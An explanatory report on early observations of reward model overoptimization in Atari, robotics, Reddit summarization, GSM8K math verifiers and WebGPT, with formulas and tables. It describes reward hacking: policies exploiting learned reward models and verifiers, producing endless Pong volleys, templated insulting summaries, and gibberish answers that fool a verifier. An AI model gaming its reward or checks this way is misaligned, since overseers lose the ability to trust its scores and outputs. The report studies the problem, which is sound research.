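# Early observations of reward model overoptimization, 2017 to 2022

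## Reward models and how optimization against them is measured

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. It gives each output a number, which developers use in place of human judgment when they train an AI system or choose among its answers. Reward model overoptimization occurs when they optimize for the number so heavily that it keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind observed the effect several times between 2017 and 2022, first in video games and then in language models, before anyone measured it systematically.

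The policy is the model that produces the outputs. The true objective is what its developers want from it, such as summaries that people like or a high game score. The proxy objective is the score they optimize instead, which in this report usually comes from a reward model.

### From human comparisons to a score

Researchers use a proxy because reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error on a numerical reward, needs too many trials for people to score them all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that training required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which made it prohibitively expensive for a person to supply the reward directly. They instead collected a modest number of human judgments, fitted a network to them, and used the network to score everything else. People then had to give feedback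 on less than 1% of what the policy did.

The arithmetic for text is similar. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labor. Each of their main reinforcement learning runs had 1 million episodes, and each episode produced a summary that needed a score.

The human judgments are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say consistently which of two things is better than to give consistent marks. To turn comparisons into a score, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number, r. They then trained it on pairs of summaries of the same post, with this loss for each pair:

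loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the first output's score minus the second's, it gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first output. Equal scores predict 50%, a one-point difference about 73%, and a two-point difference 88%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) explains the one-point conversion for its web-browsing question answerer. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred summary one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. In statistics this is called the Bradley–Terry model, and the Elo rating system in chess similarly uses the gap between two ratings to predict who wins.

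The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero. More importantly, the loss constrains scores only on the kinds of outputs that people compared. The network still scores other kinds of outputs, but it was not trained on human judgments of them.

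### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler method, best-of-n sampling (also known as rejection sampling), draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It requires no further training, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. Nakano and colleagues used n = 4, 16 and 64.

The other method changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples outputs, makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Stiennon and colleagues did not give it the bare reward model score. For a post x and a summary y, the full reward was

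R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now assigns to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made some summary e¹⁰ times (about 22,000 times) more probable than it was. The log ratio is then 10, and with β = 0.05, the value in their main runs, the penalty is half a point. Producing that summary so often pays only if the reward model rates it more than half a point above the alternatives.

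The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy to the optimized one is the log ratio averaged over the optimized policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Stiennon and colleagues penalized this divergence to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores have some basis.

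A KL penalty does not always prevent overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a later theoretical paper, showed that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are too common, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from.

### Counting optimization in nats

KL divergence also serves as a measure of how much optimization a policy has undergone. In a PPO run, researchers estimate it from samples. For best-of-n they can calculate it in advance:

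KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking every output the starting policy could produce by proxy score and giving each a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its density is 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best-of-n distribution, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

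| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,048 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.6 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

These figures are upper bounds. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disproved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a policy that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 earns the higher reward. As n grows, best-of-n sampling outputs 1 nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, which should usually hold for paragraphs of text because they can vary in so many ways.

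Best-of-n applies little optimization pressure even at large n. Once n is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Going from 64 samples to 2,048 takes 32 times as much computation and adds only 3.5 nats. In a 2022 post for OpenAI on the mathematics of the method, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao called this its main limitation. They wrote that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would require about 60,000 answers to every question. An experiment that shows no decline with best-of-64 is therefore weak evidence about what a longer search would do.

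Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) concluded in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a bad one for comparing methods. Nakano and colleagues stopped their PPO runs at between 6.8 and about 12 nats, depending on model size, and best-of-64 comes to 3.2, but this does not mean that PPO optimized the score two to four times as hard. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, human judges rated them about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved farther from the starting point. Gao and colleagues confirmed that PPO moves much farther in KL for a given effect. Best-of-n only selects from what the starting policy already produces, whereas each PPO update builds on the last one. A PPO policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward but still count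 toward the divergence.

The true objective must also be measured at each n. Nakano and colleagues estimated it more efficiently than by running best-of-n many times and averaging the results, which uses n outputs for each data point. They drew N outputs once, ranked them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best), and considered every possible subset of size n. The output of rank i wins, meaning it has the highest proxy score, in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, for instance, the four outputs win in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the six possible pairs. Weighting each output's true value by its share of wins gives an unbiased estimate for that n, and the same N outputs can be used for every smaller n. Plotting these estimates against the values from the KL formula shows how true quality changes with the amount of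 optimization.

### When the curve turns down

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a learned proxy, this takes the form of overoptimization, which means optimizing the proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020, when heavy optimization against a reward model made their summaries worse.

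A gap between the proxy score and true quality is not enough to count as overoptimization. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking the highest-scoring output then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. Gao and colleagues calculate that an output scoring 2 points above average will, on average, be only 1 point better in true quality. A higher score still means a better output on average, however hard one optimizes. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must have some other structure. They may, for example, be largest among the unusual outputs that a strong optimizer finds and that were absent from the comparisons used to train the reward model.

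To detect when further optimization of the proxy starts to lower the true objective, researchers need to measure the true objective separately. If that objective is human preference, they again face the expense of collecting human judgments, which the reward model was meant to avoid.

### Early signs in Atari games

In Atari games, the game's own score can serve as the true objective. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score, trained a reward model on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long, and used the hidden score only to evaluate the policy and to simulate human answers. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the policy learned, but a variant that used only comparisons from the start of training performed poorly. With this variant, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated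 the same sequence. Their explanation was that the policy's behavior had shifted away from what the compared clips showed, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the finished reward models from successful runs on nine games and trained new policies against them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. The results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy found loopholes in the reward model and the game score fell sharply while the predicted reward rose. The published curves show a single run for each of these games. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. When training included fresh comparisons, the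 score sometimes dipped temporarily, but new labels could lower the predicted reward for bad behavior as soon as it became common.

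## Summaries that scored higher and read worse

In Atari, researchers could tell from the game's own score when a policy was exploiting its reward model. Summaries have no built-in score, so Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge them. Most of their 2020 paper is about policies that were trained against a reward model and wrote better summaries than much larger models trained only to imitate human-written ones. In one experiment, however, they kept optimizing to see how long the improvement would last, and the summaries got worse even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

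### The task and the main result

Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. Stiennon and colleagues started from a public collection of about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About two-thirds of those they kept were about relationships. The policy had to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that would convey the post faithfully to someone who read only the summary.

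OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that labelers in an earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. For this project, the team hired about 80 contractors, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in batches and trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.

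Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback. Labelers tended to like longer summaries, and the policies learned to write close to the length limit. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the policies being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. This lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's figure to about 65%. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main pattern with openly available models and found that the gains again grew with model size.

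### Optimizing an earlier reward model too hard

To test for overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against rm3, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier stage of the project. They varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, across the policies. A smaller β allows more optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The published chart plots how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries and how often the reward model predicted they would.

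Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries became worse. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

OpenAI reported that summary quality peaked when the predicted reward was roughly equal to the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. Policies optimized past that point produced summaries with scores that human-written ones rarely reach.

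In a forum discussion of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, one reader objected that the people who judged the final policies seemed to be the same labelers who had supplied the training comparisons, so it was no surprise that they liked a model tuned to their own preferences. This is a reasonable worry about the 61% figure, but the overlap would make the overoptimization result more convincing, because a difference in taste between labelers and judges could not explain why the summaries got worse.

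The test showed that overoptimization could happen with text. Because it covered only one reward model, it could not show how the turning point depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of data.

### What the reward model had seen

Stiennon and colleagues suggested that this happened because the reward model had limited capacity and had seen a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. Their appendix lists which policies supplied the summaries, so readers can check how narrow the range was.

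The entries for rm3 total 47,145 comparisons. In 81% of them, both summaries came from people or from models trained only by imitation. The other 19% included at least one summary from a mildly optimized policy. The most heavily optimized of these policies used best-of-63 sampling, which put it 3.2 nats from its starting model. The only PPO policy was at 1.8 nats.

The failed summaries in the paper come from a policy at a KL of 250 nats from the starting model, nearly 80 times as far as anything in rm3's training data. Spread evenly over 48 tokens, this means the policy typically made each token it chose about 180 times more probable than the starting model did. The reward model scored these summaries without any training on human judgments of similar text.

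The paper also lists the KL divergence of several less extreme PPO policies:

| Policy size | Reward model | β | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | rm3 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 1.3B | rm3 | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 1.3B | rm3 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| 1.3B (final) | rm4, 1.3B | 0.05 | 18.0 |
| 6.7B (final) | rm4, 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 |

The policy moved five times as far when β was halved from 0.10 to 0.05. At β = 0.05, moving 250 nats would reduce the reward by 12.5 points, so the penalty on the failed policy was presumably much weaker.

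The final policies, at 14 and 18 nats, also went well beyond the range of rm3's data. But the researchers trained them against the newer rm4 reward models, which had about 17,600 additional comparisons. Roughly 12,000 of these included a summary from one of the three rm3 policies in the table. The rm4 training data therefore included human judgments of summaries from policies up to 19 nats from the starting point, about as far as the final policies went. This probably helped, although two policies can move equally far in different directions and produce quite different text.

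It is less clear whether the final policies stopped at the best point. Hilton and Gao later put the typical turning point for tasks such as summarization at about 10 nats, and both final policies went past that. The extra comparisons may have moved the turning point. Or the policies may have been somewhat past their peak but still better than the human-written summaries, which were not very hard to beat, since labelers gave only 23% of them a perfect score. A PPO test of rm4 at different values of β would settle this, but Stiennon and colleagues did not publish one.

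They did point to a similar failure in robotics. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, trained a robot arm to lift and stack objects. People watched videos of the robot and drew curves showing how close it was to completing the task at each moment. The team trained a reward model on these curves, used it to score a large store of recorded robot experience, and then trained the policy on those recordings alone. Early policies often exploited what the researchers called "delusions", where the reward model gave high scores to undesired behavior. To fix a delusion, an annotator drew new curves for some of the episodes that showed it, and the team retrained the reward model and then the policy. This typically took two or three rounds per task. Cabi and colleagues did not measure how performance changed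 with the amount of optimization, but their remedy matches the finding in Atari that fresh labels could correct an exploited reward model.

### The failed summaries

In one Reddit post, an athletic 28-year-old man who had always wanted to do gymnastics asked whether it was too late to start. The overoptimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", though he had not said he was putting anything off. It then claims the delay is harming his fitness and ends with a profane demand for change and the word "pls".

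Stiennon and colleagues printed eight of these summaries, which are all very similar. Each contains a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the same insult, and ends with a plea. Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and six mention an attempted compromise. The policy was producing one template with the details of each post filled in, which is the kind of collapse the KL penalty is supposed to prevent. The researchers called the summaries long, low-quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but said they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

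The paper does not explain why rm3 gave this template high scores. Some of its tests of reward models suggest a partial answer.

One test measured a bias toward length. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers chose between the original and the edited version. In the paper's appendix, when the edit made a summary longer, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 86.8% of the time, close to the 88.6% for people. When the edit made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63.6% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. The gap for shortened summaries was similar with the larger reward model, at 66.0% against 76.2% for people in the appendix and 62.6% against 76.4% in the main text.

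Another test added the sentence "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from r/tifu, a section of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The addition should make these summaries worse, but the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 26% of the time. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on a different test, which compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the doubled title higher about 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

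The failed summaries are long and end in pleas, so the policy may have learned to exploit and exaggerate these biases. Many posts in the dataset ask for advice, and a faithful summary of one should include the request. A reward model trained on such summaries could easily learn to reward a request whether or not the post contained one. This link is an inference, because Stiennon and colleagues ran the tests on their final reward models and not on rm3. The biases also do not explain the insult, the question marks or the odd spelling.

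The same reward models did well on more ordinary tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the smaller model scored the original higher 93.1% of the time. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, the larger one agreed with labelers 70.8% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other. So high accuracy on ordinary summaries did not guarantee that a reward model would stay reliable under heavy optimization. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%, but the researchers did not test whether either change allowed more optimization before the summaries got worse.

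### Optimizing for word overlap

Simpler scores have the same problem. Before reward models became common, researchers often trained summarizers to maximize ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to summarize news articles by imitation, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and by a combination of the two. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary:

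| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. The reward in training was ROUGE-L, a variant that measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order. Both metrics rank the three models the same way.

The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest score and the least readable summaries, which often trailed off into short fragments. Its summary of an article about a Formula One race ended in stray words and periods, yet it scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the other two models' summaries of the same article. Training on both ROUGE and the imitation objective kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and produced the most readable summaries. The imitation objective probably helped much as a KL penalty does,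 by keeping the model close to normal human writing while its score rose. Paulus and colleagues did not vary the amount of optimization, so their results do not show where quality began to fall.

Stiennon and colleagues did vary it, using best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048. They drew summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models: the two final ones and an earlier one trained on about three-quarters as much data. Best-of-n suits this comparison because it uses only the ranking of the summaries, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models don't matter.

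Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level when summaries were selected by ROUGE than when they were selected by any of the reward models. The paper reports that ROUGE also seemed to degrade much faster under heavy optimization, which leaves open whether quality fell at all under the reward models. A small decline, or none, would not be surprising, since even picking the best of 2,048 summaries corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats.

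ROUGE was also less useful for judging the better policies. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy. The larger reward model's agreement also fell, from about 70% to 62%. But labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on these pairs, so much of that drop may be because the summaries were harder to tell apart.

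The paper also reports, in one sentence and without showing the data, that best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average reward were equally good in these experiments. If this holds generally, quality should start to fall at about the same score under both methods, provided best-of-n uses enough samples to reach that score.

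## Best-of-n in 2021: a measured fall in math and a predicted one in WebGPT

The summarization experiments left it unclear whether best-of-n sampling against a reward model ever makes outputs worse, even with 2,048 samples. In October 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clear case in mathematics. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second network chose among them. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions, peaked at 400 and then fell. Two months later, the WebGPT team used best-of-n to choose answers to open-ended questions and saw no fall, but they tried no more than 64 answers per question.

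### Training a network to check solutions

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them, but language models of the time could not. A 6-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 20.6% right. It could not go back and correct a mistake, so one wrong step could spoil the rest of a solution.

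The researchers therefore trained a verifier, a network that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They first trained a generator, the model that writes solutions, on the human-written solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers labeled each one by checking whether its final answer was right. This gave them about 750,000 labeled solutions without anyone reading them. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers used the one with the highest verifier score as the answer.

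The verifier helped a great deal when trained on the full training set but not when trained on few problems, probably because it then memorized correct answers before it learned to recognize correct reasoning. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

The verifier's score is a proxy objective, like a reward model's, but the verifier's training labels come from an answer key rather than human preferences. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is therefore labeled correct. The test also counted only final answers, so this flaw in the labels cannot explain a fall in test accuracy.

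### Why accuracy fell after 400 solutions

Because a program can check final answers, the researchers could search much further than with human judges. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. Accuracy would not decline with a perfect verifier, because it would always pick a correct solution if there were one, and each extra solution can only raise the chance that there is one.

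Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of searching. Such solutions can arise without any intent to fool the verifier, because a generator that writes enough solutions will by chance produce some wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

A made-up example shows how this creates a peak. Suppose the generator solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and one solution in 1,000 is misleading, meaning that it is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. The verifier ranks all other wrong solutions below the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n solutions include at least one correct one and no misleading ones, which has probability

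0.999ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ

The first term is the chance of drawing no misleading solution, and the second is the chance of drawing neither a misleading nor a correct one. The success rate is 9% with 10 solutions and 57% with 100. It peaks at 72% with about 240, then drops to 66% with 400 and 37% with 1,000. With that many candidates, at least one is almost certainly correct, so sampling more mainly raises the chance of drawing a misleading one.

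The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, and the peak came at four times that number. But the training set covered 7,500 problems, so a type of mistake that occurs in one solution in 1,000 would have appeared about 750 times. Rarity alone may therefore not explain why the verifier was fooled. Another experiment suggests a different reason. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led the researchers to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Such a verifier could give a wrong solution a high score because it looks like a good one.

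Letting several solutions vote reduces this risk, because several would have to agree on the same wrong answer for it to win, whereas one misleading solution is enough under best-of-n. The researchers took the highest-scoring solutions and chose their most common final answer. With 100 solutions, it was best to let only the top three to five vote. With 3,200, the best number was about 30.

Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions for most of their other experiments because this captured most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. They reported the peak for only one size of verifier, so their result does not show whether accuracy would have peaked at a larger number of solutions with a larger verifier or one trained on more data.

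### Verifiers since GSM8K

GSM8K is now mostly of historical interest as a test. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model trained only by imitation would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 88.2% and raised this to about 93% with reinforcement learning.

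They mainly studied whether a policy can still fool a verifier, and found that it can. Their verifiers' task was easier than that of the 2021 verifier, because they were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. Simple rules can usually do this, but they may reject "180 minutes" when the correct answer is "3 hours", so the researchers had a language model recheck the answers the rules rejected.

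Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a verifier made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. It recognized 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. The fine-tuned model then provided the reward for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o as an independent judge. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's reward rose well above GPT-4o's. Later, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply and accuracy on math tests collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

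The same model without the fine-tuning was not exploited during training, but it accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols when the researchers tested it on them directly. The most robust verifiers gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. When the researchers trained a policy against one of these, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This format does not guarantee robustness, though. The 2021 verifier also gave a score without writing out its reasoning, and a large enough search still found wrong answers that it scored highly.

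### WebGPT's answers

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-based web browser. It can search, follow links and quote passages, and then writes an answer that cites those passages. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Unlike the math problems, these questions have no answer key, so Nakano and colleagues needed people to judge the answers. The citations made it easier for these labelers to check facts.

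The team first trained a policy to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing and answering. They collected around 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, using about 16,000 to train reward models and keeping the rest for evaluation. They then optimized the policy against the reward model with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-trained policy 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. On the reward model's scale, where a one-point lead means a 73% preference, these are gains of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so reinforcement learning gained less than half as much. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Labelers also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to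 the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning, some of them unrelated to overoptimization. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per answer, and it can visit many more websites and then evaluate what it found. It also avoids the careful tuning that reinforcement learning requires.

Another possible reason was that most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained policies and best-of-n, which may have made the reward model more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. The paper gives two reasons why combining the methods helped so little. Both methods optimize the same reward model, which "can easily be overoptimized", especially by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose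 from.

The remark about overoptimization is informed opinion from people who had worked closely with the model, but the paper has no curve showing human preference falling as reinforcement learning continued. The team used human evaluations to compare a couple of stopping points for the largest model, so the 58% figure comes from a run they had deliberately stopped early. That figure shows that reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n, which could be true even without overoptimization.

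### No fall up to 64 answers

WebGPT reports that human preference kept improving as n rose to 64, the largest value tested, with diminishing gains. According to OpenAI's 2022 post on best-of-n, even best-of-4 gave a significant boost.

The WebGPT paper's advice to use some rejection sampling "but not too much" is about using computation efficiently, though it can be misread as a warning about overoptimization. With a fixed compute budget for each answer, a developer can run a large model once or a smaller one several times. Nakano and colleagues found that the best choice was usually in between, and that larger budgets justified both a larger model and more samples. They therefore evaluated a 760-million-parameter model with 4 answers, a 13-billion-parameter model with 16 and the 175-billion-parameter model with 64.

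For these experiments, WebGPT replaced most human judgments with a validation reward model, a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. The first reward model chose the answers, and the second scored them. Using the first model for both would have been misleading, because some of the answers it scores highest are ones it overrates. The validation model predicted human preference well up to n = 64, though WebGPT limited this finding to policies that had not been optimized with reinforcement learning.

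In an appendix, the WebGPT team wrote that they expected the validation model to overestimate human preference at sufficiently large n, because it too would eventually become overoptimized. They did not explain why this would happen to a model that plays no part in choosing the answers, but it probably shares some mistakes with the model that does choose them. Both models learned from similar answers and human judgments, and Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that reward models are substantially correlated. As n grows, the winning answers would increasingly be ones that both models overrate.

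This prediction about the validation model does not strictly imply that human preference would fall, since preference might only level off while the validation score kept rising. Gao and colleagues later gave some indirect support for a fall. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that its scores rose and then fell under heavy optimization. In a footnote, they mention "visually similar results" in the WebGPT environment.

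### A worked example of the estimator

The same appendix gives the method for estimating best-of-n performance that Gao and colleagues reused in 2022. The method counts how many of the possible subsets of n answers each answer would win. It can reveal overoptimization, as a small example shows.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question. The training reward model ranks them from worst to best, and the validation model gives them scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0. The two models agree on the order of the first three, but the training model's favorite is one that the validation model scores at zero. The table shows how likely each answer is to win for each n:

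| Training model's rank | Validation score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (best) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Expected validation score** | | **0.75** | **0.83** | **0.50** | **0** |

With n = 2, the expected score is (1/6 × 1) + (2/6 × 2) + (3/6 × 0), or 0.83. This is slightly better than taking one answer at random, because the worst-ranked answer is never chosen and the one that scores 2 is chosen more often. With n = 3, the training model's top-ranked answer, which scores 0, is chosen three times out of four, and with n = 4 it is always chosen. The training model's average score for the chosen answer rises with each increase in n, so someone watching only that score would see steady improvement.

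The estimate for n = 4 depends on a single answer, so it is very noisy for any one question. Nakano and colleagues averaged the results over many questions. They could also draw more answers than the largest n they wanted to study, so that each estimate used several answers.

### Comparing how far each search went

Best-of-64 is 3.2 nats from the starting policy by the usual formula for KL divergence. The math verifier's accuracy peaked at 400 solutions, or about 5.0 nats, and the voting experiments with 3,200 solutions reached 7.1 nats. WebGPT therefore stopped well short of the KL divergence at which accuracy began to fall in math. Reaching it would have required more than six times as many answers to each question, each with its own browsing session. Cobbe and colleagues would also have seen only improvement if they had stopped at 64 solutions.

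WebGPT's answers would not necessarily have started to get worse at 400 samples, because quality can peak at different numbers of samples for different tasks and proxies. In the summarization experiments, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, although the policy and the posts were the same. The math verifier and WebGPT's reward model differed much more. The verifier learned from about 750,000 solutions labeled with an answer key, while the reward model learned from about 16,000 human comparisons, which are noisier, so it could have failed earlier. On the other hand, a slightly overrated answer to an open-ended question may still be quite good, while a math solution is either right or wrong.

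How much a larger n helps also depends on the starting policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analyzes how best-of-n can degrade performance when the reward model is imperfect, and emphasizes the policy's coverage, which is roughly how readily it produces good responses. If good responses are common, a small n is enough to find one, and increasing n brings little benefit and more chances of selecting a bad response that the reward model overrates. A larger n may be worth that risk if good responses are rare.

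Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula also overstates the depth when outputs repeat. Short arithmetic solutions probably repeat more often than paragraphs based on different web pages, so the peak in math may have come at somewhat less than 5.0 nats.

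## From scattered observations to a measured curve

By the end of 2021, researchers had seen overoptimization in games, robotics, summaries and math, but they could not calculate how far they could train a policy against a new reward model before quality fell. Calculating this requires a formula, and fitting one requires many measurements in which only one thing changes at a time.

The early experiments had too few data points to establish a general curve for overoptimization. The summarization curve came from one reward model, while the final policies were trained with newer reward models that had learned from more data. The math team reported a peak in performance for only one size of verifier, and the WebGPT team sampled no more than 64 answers per question. Each project also measured quality in its own way, so nobody could combine the results into one curve.

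### What one point on a curve costs

Measuring more points on the curve would have been expensive because each point required many human comparisons. If people prefer a policy's outputs to a fixed set of alternatives a fraction p of the time, the standard error of the rate measured from N comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/N). Near p = 0.5 this is 0.5/√N, so a standard error of one percentage point requires 2,500 comparisons.

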